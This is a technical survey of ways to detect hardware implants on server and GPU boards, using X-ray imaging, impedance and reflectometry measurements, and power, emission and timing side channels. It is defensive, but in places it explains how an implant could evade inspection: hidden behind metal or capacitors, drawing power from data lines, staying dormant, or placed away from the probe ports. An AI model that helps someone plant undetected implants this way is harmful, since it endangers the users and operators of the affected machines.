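Electronics factories already X-ray boards to check solder joints, and they do it much faster. The manufacturer ViTrox advertises 1.85 seconds per field of view and resolutions from 2 to 30 micrometers. Electronics For You's *High-Speed 3D X-Ray Inspection System* describes another maker's machine, which has a resolution of 7 to 25 micrometers and takes boards of up to 1,000 by 660 mm. ViTrox's *V810Ai QX1* page lists a model that takes boards up to 1.32 meters square and 25 kg, which is large enough for a GPU baseboard.

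Many of these machines save time by using tomosynthesis, which reconstructs slices from a few radiographs taken over a limited range of angles. According to SMT007 Magazine, tomosynthesis approaches the speed of the production line and exposes the board to less radiation than CT. Having so few views causes depth blur here too, but the blur matters less for a solder ball than for thin, closely spaced copper layers.

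Like optical inspection machines, X-ray inspection machines check only what their program covers. Nordson MATRIX describes software that creates the list of inspection points from the board's design data and judges each solder joint by a prepared set of rules. Manufacturers now market such equipment for AI server boards, but still to find bad joints. Panel Builder & Systems Integrator's *How to Achieve Next-Level Clarity for Complex GenAI Server Boards* (2026) promotes an Omron CT machine for finding faulty connections under heat sinks and shields.

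Even so, the images may contain evidence of an implant that the program does not check for. A vendor could save the images and compare each board's with those of hundreds of others, much as Weiss's software reuses optical inspection images. This would probably expose an added chip or a replaced package on a few boards. It is less likely to reveal changes to inner layers, because the machine's normal inspections don't require sharp images of them.

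### X-ray fingerprints

X-ray images can also show whether a board is the same one that left the factory. Solder joints contain small bubbles, called voids, whose size and position differ from board to board. *A New Method to Authenticate Components and PCB Assemblies* proposes using these voids, cracks, and slight differences in the alignment of parts as a fingerprint.

*TREX-F* (Sarkar, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a procedure. The software extracts edges, outlines and other distinctive features from CT slices and converts them into a code similar to a QR code. The buyer CT-scans the delivered board and checks the new code against the original. Average accuracy was at least 95 percent on three types of small computer board: an Arduino Uno, a Raspberry Pi 4 and an STM32 board.

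The fingerprint would be a good defense against someone swapping the whole board in transit. It might also reveal that someone had removed and replaced a chip, since melting the solder changes the voids. Zhu and colleagues' electrical measurements hardly changed when they resoldered a chip, so the two methods could complement each other. But a fingerprint covers only the joints in the image, so an implant elsewhere would leave it unchanged. The factory and the buyer also need comparable machines and must scan the board at the same angle. Like other factory records, the fingerprint does not help against seeding.

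### Whether X-rays would find an implant

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers put implants into server boards, X-rayed them alongside untouched boards and counted misses and false alarms. The via and trace studies measured how well software copied a design. The two pairs of X-ray images in Fridman and colleagues' test represented manufacturing defects.

Physics suggests that a chip under a shield or between board layers should be visible from its metal connections, if the resolution is high enough and nothing dense is in the way. A programmable chip in place of a resistor, as in Hudson's demonstration, should also look different inside. An added trace is harder to see, and a via that extends one layer too far is harder still. X-rays cannot reveal the contents of a memory chip, and board scans are far too coarse to show altered transistors. Changes inside a chip's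 package may also be hard to detect. *Lurking in the Shadows* (2025) addresses the challenge of finding Trojans there that exploit electromigration, in which electric current gradually moves metal atoms.

An attacker could also hide a change behind dense metal. Guo and colleagues proposed building such metal into boards to stop competitors from copying them. In their test on a six-layer board, extra solder hid the surrounding traces and connections on every layer. Their full design would also reroute traces under the metal, so that nobody could guess the hidden connections from where the traces enter and leave. If an attacker added a patch of tungsten, it would stand out in a comparison with a good reference. Metal that belongs on the board, such as a heat sink, a power component or a dense group of solder balls, would be a more convenient hiding place. The inspector should therefore record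 the areas where the image is unreadable instead of counting them as clean.

### Radiation dose

X-rays can damage the electronics they pass through. They release electric charge inside a chip's insulating layers, which can alter how its transistors switch. Flash memory stores data as trapped charge, so a large enough dose can also corrupt the firmware stored there. The damage accumulates over repeated scans.

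Dose is measured in grays, or joules of absorbed energy per kilogram. ViTrox cites a limit of 30 milligrays, which it calls severe, for its inspections and says that some customers' boards receive 15 or less. These figures apply to a quick factory inspection, not to CT. A machine that delivered 15 milligrays in 1.85 seconds would, at the same rate, deliver about 29 grays in an hour, roughly a thousand times the limit. The actual CT dose could be far lower or higher, depending on the source, its distance and any filters, but factory experience does not prove that a long scan is safe.

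Before scanning a machine that will go into service, the inspector should ask the makers of its memory and GPUs for their dose limits, and have the X-ray operator measure the dose at the board. A thin metal filter can remove low-energy X-rays, which chips readily absorb but which add little to the image. Shielding the memory also reduces its dose, but hides whatever is behind the shield. The inspector should read out the firmware before and after the scan, compare the two copies, and test the machine under load. Since a passing test does not rule out a shorter working life, the longest and most detailed scans are best kept for sample boards that will not go into service.

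## Measuring the impedance of power networks, traces and buses

An implant that a camera misses and that is hard to see in an X-ray image still has to connect to a circuit, which changes how current flows there even when the implant is switched off. An inspector can look for this change by measuring the delivered board's impedance and comparing it with that of a golden sample. The measurement needs no X-ray machine and does not damage the board, but normal differences between genuine boards and the board's own capacitors can each hide the effect of a small implant.

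### Why an added part changes the response

Impedance is a circuit's opposition to alternating current, measured in ohms. A resistor's impedance is about the same at every frequency. A capacitor's impedance falls as the frequency *f* rises, while an inductor's increases. For a capacitance *C* and an inductance *L*, the sizes are:

*Z*<sub>C</sub> = 1/(2π*fC*) and *Z*<sub>L</sub> = 2π*fL*

Every real part has some resistance, capacitance and inductance, because even a short piece of metal has inductance. The effects of capacitance and inductance oppose each other, and at one frequency they cancel. This is resonance, and it happens at:

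*f* = 1/(2π√(*LC*))

On an impedance profile, which plots impedance against frequency, a part's resonance usually appears as a dip. Interactions between parts can also produce peaks.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with an ATtiny85, the type of microcontroller Elkins soldered to the Cisco firewall. They modeled the chip as a capacitance of 0.9 nanofarads (nF) in series with an inductance of 21 nanohenries and a resistance of 3 ohms. By the formula, it should resonate at about 37 MHz. When they connected the chip to a test board's power supply, a dip appeared at about 30 MHz. This is close to the prediction, since the board adds its own capacitance and inductance. The chip's metal and silicon caused the dip, so the chip did not have to be running a program.

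The power delivery network (PDN) is a good place to measure because nearly every chip on the board draws power from it. But a board has many separate supplies, called voltage domains, each with its own regulator. When the power is off, the regulators disconnect the domains from one another, so an inspector who measures only the 3.3-volt supply may miss an implant on the 1.8-volt supply.

### Measuring an unpowered board

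The usual instrument is a vector network analyzer. It sends a sine wave into the circuit at one frequency after another and records how much of the wave reflects back or passes through. The reflection coefficient, *S*<sub>11</sub>, is the reflected wave divided by the wave sent in. The impedance is then:

*Z* = *Z*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *S*<sub>11</sub>)/(1 − *S*<sub>11</sub>)

*Z*<sub>0</sub> is the impedance of the instrument's cables, normally 50 ohms. *S*<sub>11</sub> is generally a complex number, because the reflected wave can be out of step with the original. In a simple case where *S*<sub>11</sub> is −0.992, the formula gives an impedance of 50 × 0.008/1.992, or about 0.2 ohms. That was the low-frequency impedance of Zhu and colleagues' test board. They then added a 1-ohm resistor to the supply line, as an attacker might do to track a chip's power use and work out its secret keys. The impedance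 rose sixfold to 1.2 ohms, but this changed *S*<sub>11</sub> by only about 4 percent, to −0.953.

Low impedances are much easier to tell apart by measuring how much of the signal gets past the power network to the analyzer's other port. That fraction is about 0.8 percent at 0.2 ohms and 4.6 percent at 1.2 ohms. Zhu and colleagues used this method, sweeping from 300 kHz to 3 GHz and recording 1,024 points per curve.

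The researchers first calibrated the analyzer to remove the effects of its cables. They then touched the board with a homemade probe with two spring-loaded tips, one for power and one for ground. The tips could be set 0.05 to 4 mm apart, and each probe cost about $20. The inspector should not place the probe right beside a capacitor, because the capacitor's low impedance would dominate the reading.

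### How PDNPulse compares two boards

Zhu and colleagues' method, PDNPulse, measures a domain at several points, called ports. The self-impedance of a port describes the network as seen from that point. The transfer impedance between two ports is the voltage that appears at one when current enters the other, divided by that current. Transfer impedance is noisier than self-impedance, but it can reveal changes between the ports. With *n* ports there are *n*(*n* + 1)/2 different curves, so five ports give 15 and six give 21.

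The researchers compared pairs of curves using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, and each can change speed but not go backwards, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. Like dynamic time warping, it tolerates a slight shift between similar curves. The researchers first took logarithms of the impedances so that the high-frequency part would not dominate, then combined the distances for all the curves into one score for each pair of boards.

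The inspector can set the alarm threshold by scoring every pair of genuine boards and taking, for example, the mean score plus three standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one genuine pair in 740 would exceed this threshold. With only a few genuine boards, though, the mean and standard deviation are rough estimates.

### Results on seven kinds of board

The table lists the boards in the main experiments. "Yes" in the last column means a single threshold separated every genuine board from every altered or substituted one.

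| Board | Units | Difference | Ports | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom microcontroller board, 2 layers | 4, with implants that could be switched in | Microcontroller, sampling resistor | 1 | Yes |
| Arduino Due, 2 layers | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Three implants added to the design | 3 or 5 | Yes |
| PYNQ-Z1, 6 layers | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | 4 | Yes |
| PYNQ-Z2, 6 layers | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | 4 | No |
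| MSI H310M motherboard, 6 layers | 4 from one production line, 3 from another | One transistor | 6 | Yes |
| Intel I350-T4 network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper parts | 3 | Yes |
| Arduino Uno | 13 official, 26 from two other makers | Board made by another company | 3 | Yes |

The Arduino Due experiment comes closest to a search for implants on a commercial design. The altered boards had three implants: a transistor that leaked data through an indicator light, a microcontroller that could erase the flash memory, and a pair of logic chips that could crash the system. Every altered board had all three, except one that was missing a logic chip, so the result does not show that PDNPulse would have caught any one of them alone.

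Accuracy on the Due boards also depended on the choice of ports. With a single port, it ranged from 62.2 to 91.1 percent. With any four of the five ports, it was 100 percent. These percentages match whole numbers of pairs out of the 45 pairs of boards the researchers compared, 25 of which included an altered board. Raising an alarm for every pair would have been 56 percent accurate, so the worst port was only slightly better than no measurement.

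The seven motherboards are more like server boards. When the researchers swapped the one transistor that differed between the production lines, the curves swapped too, which is good evidence that the method can detect a change in a single small part. But one of the six ports was right at that transistor, and the difference appeared mainly in curves involving that port. The experiment is much weaker evidence that six ports could detect a change anywhere on the board.

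The researchers also measured the network cards through the motherboard, leaving each card in its slot and probing the slot's 12-volt pin. The motherboard and connector reduced the difference between genuine and counterfeit cards, but a single threshold still separated them. This could be a convenient way to check GPU modules, which also plug into a larger board, although a module has far more capacitors than a network card.

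### When genuine batches look different

The threshold failed on the PYNQ-Z2 boards because the genuine units differed too much from each other. Two had main chips from week 33 of 2020, and the third had a chip from week 21. The third board differed more from the other two than one of them did from a board with a recycled chip. Elegoo's Arduino Uno boards also fell into two batches that looked identical but had different curves, probably because of a change in component supplier.

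Zhu and colleagues address this by collecting examples from every batch. Their software finds the three known boards most similar to the new one and assigns it to the batch that most of them belong to. On the Uno boards, this was reliably 100 percent accurate with three ports and four examples from each of four groups. But the groups included the boards standing in for counterfeits, so the software already had examples of what it was meant to detect. An inspector has no examples of an unknown implant, and a majority vote will assign even a tampered board to one of the known groups. The inspector still needs a limit on how much a board's measurements may differ from those of its nearest group.

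Manufacturing faults cause a similar problem. One altered Due board's curve differed noticeably from those of the other four, and the researchers could not see why. Knowing which frequencies changed could help narrow down the cause. *There's Waldo* describes software that ranks frequencies by how strongly they influenced a tampering classifier's decision.

### How capacitors hide an implant

Boards have decoupling capacitors near their chips to supply brief bursts of current and keep the voltage steady. They do this by giving the power network a low impedance, which also makes small added components harder to detect. At 10 MHz, an ideal 470 nF capacitor has an impedance of about 0.03 ohms, while Zhu and colleagues' model of the ATtiny85 microcontroller has about 16 ohms. Connecting the microcontroller in parallel with the capacitor changes the combined impedance by about 0.2 percent, which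 is much less than the ordinary variation in the capacitor.

The researchers simulated an attacker who takes advantage of this. Their model had six positions in a row, with the regulator at one end, the main chip at the other and four groups of capacitors in between. They put the microcontroller in the 470 nF group and let component values vary by 10 percent. Measuring self-impedance at any other position gave an accuracy of at most 52.3 percent, about the same as guessing. Transfer impedance worked better when the two ports were on either side of the microcontroller, but accuracy fell as the ports moved apart, to 59.3 percent when they were at opposite ends of the network. Doubling the capacitors from six to 12 made both kinds of measurement worse.

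This is a serious problem for GPU boards. Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi (2026), in *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers*, explain that designers set a target impedance by dividing the largest acceptable voltage drop by the largest sudden change in current. They then add capacitors wherever the network exceeds the target. A GPU may run at 0.8 volts and draw more than 1,000 amps. If the voltage can drop by 5 percent (0.04 volts) during a 1,000-amp step, the target is 40 millionths of an ohm, which is 5,000 times lower than the low-frequency impedance of Zhu and colleagues' custom board. Even measuring it accurately is difficult, because less than two millionths of the analyzer's signal would get past the network.

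According to Zahner and colleagues, capacitors on the main board stop being useful to the processor above about 10 MHz because of inductance in the board, the socket and the capacitors themselves. An implant near the probe may therefore be easier to detect at higher frequencies. But the same inductance electrically separates distant parts of the board, so the inspector would need more ports.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that detection is harder on large, high-performance boards with many capacitors. Their main answer is also to use more ports, though their simulation used at most two at a time. They also suggest including the high-frequency resonances between the board's copper planes, which the simulation left out. They note that an attacker who hides an implant among capacitors may need a long, conspicuous wire to reach the signal it is meant to alter.

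These are reasonable arguments, but the researchers did not test them on a board with a GPU's power supply. The work also grows quickly with the number of ports, since 20 ports in one domain would require 210 curves. Focusing on likely targets, such as the BMC and its flash memory, probably makes more sense. These chips need much less current than a GPU, so their supplies need fewer capacitors.

It is also uncertain whether impedance measurements can detect very small implants. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues could detect a chip with a capacitance of 0.12 picofarads, in a three-pin package about 3 mm across. They give the lower limit as 1.8 femtofarads (0.0018 picofarads), but this seems to be a mistake, because the fraction of the ATtiny85's capacitance that they state works out to 45 femtofarads. Even the 0.12-picofarad result should be treated with caution, because that capacitance has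 an impedance of about 440 ohms at 3 GHz and more at lower frequencies, so it hardly changes a low-impedance network.

### Echoes from boards and chips

A simpler method, ScatterVerif, uses only the reflected signal, as Safa and colleagues did in their capacitor test. Mosavirik, Schaumont and colleagues (2022) call this signal an electrical "echo" in *Toward High-Confidence System-Level Tamper Detection using Impedance Sensing*. They measured 20 genuine microcontroller kits, in two groups of 10, to see how much manufacturing variation changed the echo. They also measured kits with a cut trace, an added via, short circuits or missing parts. Cut traces and added vias are useful tests because some attacks change the wiring without adding a chip. However, the kits were small and simple, and capacitors can hide tampering from a single reflection measurement, as they can from a single PDNPulse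 port.

The method also works on individual chips. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) reports that aged chips reflect signals differently from new ones in certain frequency bands, which could expose recycled parts sold as new. The chip needs no test program or extra circuitry, and the analyzer is portable.

### Sensors inside a chip

A chip can also measure the power network it is connected to. *ImpedanceVerif* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik, 2023) describes a sensor inside a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. One circuit drew current in pulses at a chosen frequency. Another contained a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches more slowly when the supply voltage drops. Dividing the change in voltage by the change in current gives an estimate of the impedance.

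The researchers measured the impedance of small Digilent development boards at 152 frequencies between 100 Hz and 588 MHz, and each scan took a few seconds. The table shows the largest change in average impedance for each kind of tampering.

| Change | Largest difference (thousandths of an ohm) |
|---|---|
| None, same board measured again | 1.67 |
| Three 470 nF capacitors removed | 3.83 |
| Eight 47 nF capacitors removed | 5.95 |
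| Electromagnetic probe held near the chip | 13.65 |
| Chip package partly polished away | 18.49 |
| Resistor of 0.01 ohms added to the supply | 52.08 |

The sensor is very sensitive, since the probe did not touch the chip. The changes tested were meant to represent someone preparing to extract secrets from a chip, and none of them added an implant. The alarm threshold was chosen after the results were known. The comparison with no tampering used the same board on different days, so it measures how repeatable the readings are, not how much genuine boards vary.

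The factory would have to store a reference measurement for each server, which would help against interdiction but not seeding. The sensor covers only its own voltage domain and works only when the board has power. Boards without an FPGA would need a redesign to include one or a similar sensor.

Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) extended the idea in *ChipletQuake* to packages that contain several pieces of silicon, called chiplets. The chiplets sit on an interposer, a layer of silicon that wires them together. Many of the largest AI chips are built this way. The researchers used an AMD FPGA with three programmable chiplets. One chiplet sent pulses into the shared power network and measured the voltage with a grid of sensors, without exchanging data with its neighbors.

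In one test, the neighboring chiplet contained an encryption circuit, either clean or with a Trojan designed to leak the key. The measurements distinguished the two without needing the Trojan to be active. In another test, they distinguished a design with 129 connections across the interposer from one with 133. Repeated measurements of the clean encryption circuit stayed within the threshold.

Monfared and colleagues made these changes by reprogramming the FPGA, so the silicon and the interposer stayed the same. Their test therefore excluded the manufacturing variation an inspector would face when comparing two chips. Moving an identical circuit to different positions on a chiplet changed the readings, so a harmless design revision could cause a false alarm. The method also needs a reference measurement from before the tampering.

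### Reflections along traces and buses

Time-domain reflectometry measures a single trace or cable from one end. The instrument sends a sudden change in voltage down the line. Part of the signal reflects wherever the impedance changes, and the time it takes to return gives the distance to that point. Signals travel through typical board material at about 15 cm per nanosecond, so a reflection that returns after one nanosecond comes from about 7.5 cm away. If the impedance drops from 50 to 45 ohms there, about 5 percent of the voltage reflects, with its sign reversed.

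A soldered wire, a probe and an added chip each change a line's impedance where they touch it. An adapter board inserted between a memory module and its socket should be easier to detect, since it adds joints and makes the line longer. Unlike measuring the power network, measuring the line can locate the change. The disadvantage is that a server board has thousands of traces, and the inspector has to connect to each one separately.

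Circuits built into the chips could do this automatically. Xu, Mauldin and colleagues describe one such system, DIVOT, in *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base*. DIVOT monitors a bus, the set of wires that carries data between chips such as a processor and its memory. It uses the rapid voltage changes in normal data as its test signal, so it does not have to interrupt traffic. It compares the reflections of this signal with a stored pattern of the tiny impedance variations along the line, which differ even between lines of the same design.

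The reflections can be weaker than the electrical noise, so DIVOT repeatedly checks whether the voltage at one moment is above a reference level. Noise makes the result vary, but the share of positive results indicates the underlying voltage. DIVOT repeats this at slightly shifted moments to build a waveform with a resolution finer than a millimeter. The circuitry required is much simpler than that of a laboratory instrument.

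Xu and colleagues built a prototype with a single data line on a six-layer board. It completed a check within 50 microseconds. Its equal error rate for identifying the line (the rate at which false matches and false alarms are equally common) was below 0.06 percent at room temperature. The false alarm rate rose to 0.14 percent when the temperature varied between 23 and 75°C, and vibration and sound raised the equal error rate to as much as 0.27 percent.

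These error rates are low for a single check but would cause frequent false alarms in continuous monitoring. A system that checked every 50 microseconds would make 20,000 checks per second, so an error rate of 0.06 percent would produce 12 false alarms per second. Requiring several consecutive failures before raising an alarm would reduce that number, and Xu and colleagues expect that monitoring several wires would also help. The rates measure how well DIVOT tells one line from another, so its detection rate for small implants could be different.

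Encryption is another way to protect a bus, but Wei and Yang object in *Introducing DIVOT* that it takes time and power. Harrison and colleagues still recommend starting with it wherever both chips support it, because an implant on an encrypted and authenticated line, however small, can neither read the data nor change it unnoticed. That seems right for new designs. Physical monitoring is more useful for simple switches, power controls and other circuits that cannot use encryption.

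### Implants that avoid the power network

PDNPulse assumes that an implant draws power from the board. Zhu and colleagues consider a battery impractical, since most commercial ones are more than 6 mm across. Coils and light sensors that collect energy from their surroundings also tend to be large enough to see. An implant could instead draw power from a data line, but only if it didn't disturb the signal and the line stayed at a high voltage long enough to supply it.

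The researchers knew of no reported attack that used any of these methods, but a finished version of Hudson's implant could plausibly draw power from the data line. The resistor Hudson replaced had only two contacts, so a chip of the same shape would have no separate power connection, and measuring the power network might not reveal it. Reflectometry on the data line would be more likely to detect the chip, unless it closely imitated the resistor.

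Some attacks need no power, such as moving two traces closer together so that signals leak from one to the other, or reprogramming a genuine memory chip and soldering it back. Zhu and colleagues leave the detection of these attacks to functional tests and software checks.

An attacker who does use the power network could try to cancel the implant's effect with extra components. This might work at a few frequencies, but resistors, capacitors and inductors behave too differently to cancel one another across the whole range. It would be easier to learn which ports the inspector uses and put the implant far from them. The inspector should keep the choice of ports secret and vary it between machines, which requires golden-sample measurements at every port the inspector might use.

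## Fingerprinting a running machine by power, emissions and timing

A running machine produces signals that an inspector can measure, whereas measuring impedance requires sending a signal into the board. The machine draws current, gives off heat and electromagnetic waves, and takes time to respond to commands. Engineers call these signals side channels because they carry information about a circuit's activity without being its intended output. An implant needs power to work, and one that changes data usually adds a delay as well. The inspector looks for the extra power or delay by comparing the machine with a reference running the same program.

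### What each signal can show

*A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (2023) treats a chip's measured power as a sum:

measured power = dynamic power + leakage power + measurement noise + Trojan power

Transistors use dynamic power when they switch, and a little current leaks through them even when they don't. A Trojan inside a chip therefore adds some leakage whenever the chip is on, and dynamic power once something activates it.

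Changing currents also produce electromagnetic emissions. A small probe held over the board picks up mostly the currents nearest to it, which helps locate an unexpected source. Harrison and colleagues cite research that uses these emissions to track what a processor is executing. But the field weakens quickly with distance, and a heat sink or cold plate keeps the probe away from the chips underneath.

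An infrared camera may reveal a tiny chip by its heat. A chip that draws 15 milliwatts and warms by 200°C per watt will be about 3°C warmer than its surroundings. That difference might be visible on a cool, idle board, but probably not beside a hot GPU with air blowing across it.

Timing is most useful against an implant that intercepts data, changes it and sends it on.

### Recording a fingerprint

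The inspector runs the same workload on the reference machine and the delivered machine. An instrument records each machine's power or emissions as a trace, a series of readings over time. Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, ran a processor-heavy program for 80 seconds on each of their small computers, with the clock fixed at 1 GHz and then at 1.5 GHz.

The inspector repeats the run many times and aligns the traces, usually using a signal that marks the start of the program. Without alignment, a peak that appeared at slightly different times in two traces would look like a difference between them. Averaging the traces reduces random noise by a factor equal to the square root of the number of traces, so 100 traces cut it tenfold. The inspector compares the average with the reference and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than the normal variation among genuine machines.

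An attacker who knows the test program could design an implant that stays inactive during the test. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the programs secret and varying the clock speed, memory use and other settings. The test should also cover startup, because Elkins's chip acted while the firewall was starting.

### A few milliwatts beside a kilowatt

Suppose an implant draws 15 mW from the 3.3-volt supply of a firmware memory chip, in a server where a single GPU draws 1,000 watts. The inspector could measure the whole server's power at its input or only the power drawn from the 3.3-volt supply. The table uses round numbers assumed for illustration: the parts on that supply normally draw 100 mW, readings fluctuate randomly by 1 percent, and genuine units differ by 5 percent.

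| | At the server input | On the 3.3-volt supply |
|---|---|---|
| Normal power | 1,000 W | 100 mW |
| Implant as a share of normal power | 0.0015% | 15% |
| Random fluctuation | 10 W | 1 mW |
| Implant divided by fluctuation | 0.0015 | 15 |
| Readings needed for the implant to be three times the noise | 4 million | 1 |
| Normal difference between genuine units | 50 W | 5 mW |

At one reading per second, 4 million readings would take 46 days. Even that many would not be enough to detect the implant, because averaging removes only random noise, and two genuine GPUs could still differ by 50 watts, more than 3,000 times the implant's power. Detection would be harder with eight GPUs running.

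On the 3.3-volt supply, the implant's power draw is detectable in a single reading and is three times the normal difference between units. But the draw of a 1 mW implant would be no larger than the noise there, and averaging readings would not help much because genuine units differ from one another by five times that amount.

The inspector can also reduce the background power draw by leaving the server in standby, with its BMC on and its GPUs off. If the server then draws 20 watts, the implant's share of the total is 50 times what it was with the GPU running. Standby still powers the BMC and its memory, which are likely targets, but the test would miss an implant that is powered only when the server is fully on.

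In *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection Under Realistic Variations*, Kocabas and Bayrakci apply the same principle on a smaller scale by studying the effect of separating power supplies inside a chip. They object that most earlier research either lacked a realistic model of variation or used large Trojans that were easier to detect.

### Power monitors on the board

*Hardware Trojan Detection on a PCB Through Differential Power Monitoring* (Piliposyan, Khursheed and Rossi, 2022) describes a prototype board with this kind of local measurement built in. One monitor measures the power entering the board, and others measure the power going to individual chips. Subtracting the chips' power from the total leaves the power used by everything else. If that remainder is 40 mW on a genuine board and 55 mW on a delivered one, something may be drawing an extra 15 mW.

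The prototype detected added components, and the researchers accounted for temperature and manufacturing variation. The monitors took up little space and hardly affected the board's performance. However, a buyer cannot easily add them to a finished server, and a factory that installs an implant could also tamper with the monitors.

Measurement errors also add up. Suppose a server had one power monitor for each of its eight GPUs and one for the total, each with an independent error of 1 watt. Subtracting the GPU readings from the total would give a result uncertain by about 3 watts, which is 200 times the power of a 15 mW implant. Differential monitoring is therefore more promising for a small group of low-power chips, such as the BMC and its memory, than for a GPU baseboard.

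The subtraction also fails if the implant takes its power from a data pin on a genuine chip, because that chip's monitor counts the implant's power as the chip's own. *PCB Hardware Trojan Run-time Detection Through Machine Learning* (Piliposyan and Khursheed, 2022) addresses this by training two programs to recognize normal power readings. One draws a boundary around the normal readings, and the other flags a reading unusually far from its neighbors.

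The researchers recorded genuine readings from a prototype board and added the simulated effects of 100 categories of implant. They scored the programs by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. For a 50 mW implant, F1 was above 99.7 percent, and Piliposyan's later thesis gives 99 percent for a 15 mW one. In tests on the physical board, one program's results differed from the simulation by 5.9 percent on average. That difference is small for a prototype but much larger than the 1 percent error in simulation, so the 99 percent is not a reliable estimate of the physical board's detection rate.

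These are probably the most relevant power experiments for an implant like Hudson's, which would have to draw power from a data line. But they used one purpose-built design, without a kilowatt processor nearby.

### Sensors on traces and scan chains

*Board-Level Hardware Trojan Detection Using on-Chip Touch Sensor* (2022) describes a way for a chip to check the traces connected to it. The chip feeds a small constant current into a trace and measures how quickly the voltage rises. A current of one microamp takes 10 microseconds to raise the voltage of a 10-picofarad trace by one volt, and an implant that adds 2 picofarads would increase this to 12 microseconds. The sensor also measures insulation resistance, which falls if current leaks through an added part.

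In the experiment, the researchers used a microprocessor's own current source and voltage converter to measure a trace before and after attaching an implant. The readings changed, but the setup only imitated a board full of components. Because the test compared a trace with itself, it also didn't measure how readings vary between genuine boards. The Japanese public research agency NEDO (2020) describes a project to build related sensors into a security chip and use them to locate an implant on the board.

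Boundary scan, which factories use to test connections, can also supply a fingerprint. Its test cells form a chain through which the tester passes ones and zeros. To measure the delay between two cells, the tester repeatedly sends a change from 0 to 1, shortening the wait before the second cell reads it until the change arrives too late. Delays vary slightly from unit to unit, so the factory can record a set of them as each unit's fingerprint.

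Much of this chain runs inside the chips, so the signature is better for detecting a replaced chip than a chip added to a trace. Adding a 2-picofarad load to a typical 50-ohm trace would delay a signal by only about 50 picoseconds, as much as making the trace 7.5 mm longer.

*SILVerIn* (2021) uses the same test circuitry but measures supply current instead of delay. The researchers sent test patterns into an FPGA and a microcontroller on 20 custom boards, then converted the supply currents of the chips and the whole board into digital signatures. The signatures were stable at different supply voltages, and replacing the FPGA changed them detectably. The researchers did not report adding a small implant.

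### Delays on links

*Detecting Hardware Trojans in PCBs Using Side Channel Loopbacks* (Pearce, Surabhi and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for implants that alter data. The researchers connected an output of an industrial controller board to one of its inputs. Software changed the output and timed how long the change took to reach the input. They also recorded power, magnetic fields and counts of processor events.

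*Week 7*, a university lecture by Pearce (2026), reports a test of 500 cycles. A normal command to the pin took about 220 nanoseconds, and an implant built from a small microcontroller added about 600 nanoseconds to each cycle. A signal could travel some 90 meters of board trace in those 600 nanoseconds, so differences in wiring could not explain the delay. The tests detected every implant that altered data. Implants that only read data do not need to delay the signal, so a timing test may miss them.

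Programmable logic can alter a signal faster than a microcontroller can, but its input and output circuits still add some delay, according to UNSW's lecture notes, *Week 7* (2026). Some connections hide delays. On I²C, a slow two-wire bus, a device may hold the clock line to make the other side wait. An implant can do this to gain time to change a message, and the receiver will treat the wait as normal.

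SPI, the bus that firmware memory chips commonly use, has no such feature. An implant there has to keep up with the clock, so the message takes no longer than usual. The inspector has to look for errors or electrical changes instead.

Chowdhury and colleagues timed network links between whole boards. They grouped the links that should behave alike and scored how much their measurements overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. A score below 0.5 raised an alarm. When they moved one board behind a router set up to spy on its traffic, the change was detectable from both the link's speed and its delay. Connection setup time was less useful.

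A link-speed test also exposed a replaced board, but the replacement had a 100-megabit network port where the original had a gigabit one, a tenfold slowdown that a careful attacker would avoid. The method could still help find an unauthorized device between two servers if the test covers several links that should perform equally.

### Implants that stay dormant

An implant may stay inactive for months, as one of the NSA's beacons apparently did, so a test on delivery day might miss its activity. The ATtiny85 microcontroller in Elkins's demonstration can draw about 20 mW while running, but only around a microwatt in its deepest sleep mode. A microwatt is a thousandth of the random fluctuation on the 3.3-volt supply in the earlier example.

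Researchers have studied dormant Trojans mostly inside chips, using small test circuits. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026) trains a neural network on power traces from clean circuits. The network predicts each reading from the previous 50, and large errors suggest a Trojan. The traces came from a dataset covering an encryption circuit and a serial communication circuit on two FPGA boards. The Trojans in the dataset occupied 0.29 to 4.46 percent of the original circuit's area.

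To find the smallest detectable effect, the researchers simulated a dormant Trojan by adding random noise to clean traces. Accuracy was 55.7 percent when the noise was 1 percent of peak power, 80.2 percent at 3 percent and 92.2 percent at 5 percent. They conclude that Trojans with an effect below 3 percent may escape detection. Real dormant Trojans could be harder to detect, since steady leakage would raise the whole trace slightly instead of making it less predictable.

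The survey of side-channel methods reports that another power test has difficulty detecting Trojans that make up about 0.5 percent of the circuit or less. In a Rubin GPU, 0.5 percent of the transistors would be about 1.7 billion, far more than a Trojan needs.

Sensors inside the chip can take measurements closer to the Trojan. *Genetic Algorithm for Hardware Trojan Detection with Ring Oscillator Network RON* (2020) describes tests on 33 fabricated chips containing networks of ring oscillators, whose speed changes when nearby circuits draw power. Earlier work with these networks had missed some chips with Trojans, so the researchers used software to choose the most informative oscillators. They assumed that trusted reference chips were available.

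Another approach measures how a chip reflects a radio signal, so it does not depend on the Trojan drawing power. Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) used it in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*. The chip's impedance changes as its transistors switch, which alters the reflected signal, and a dormant Trojan's extra circuitry can affect those changes. Zajic (2020), one of the researchers, describes a test on an FPGA encryption circuit whose Trojan activated only on one particular 128-bit input, so ordinary testing would almost never have triggered it. A metal heat sink would make the same measurement much harder on a GPU.

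### When the baseline moves

Power can also change for harmless reasons. Dynamic power is roughly proportional to clock frequency multiplied by the square of the voltage. If a GPU raises both by 1 percent, its dynamic power rises by about 3 percent, or up to 30 watts for a kilowatt GPU. Leakage increases with temperature, so a machine with warmer coolant may draw more power while doing the same work.

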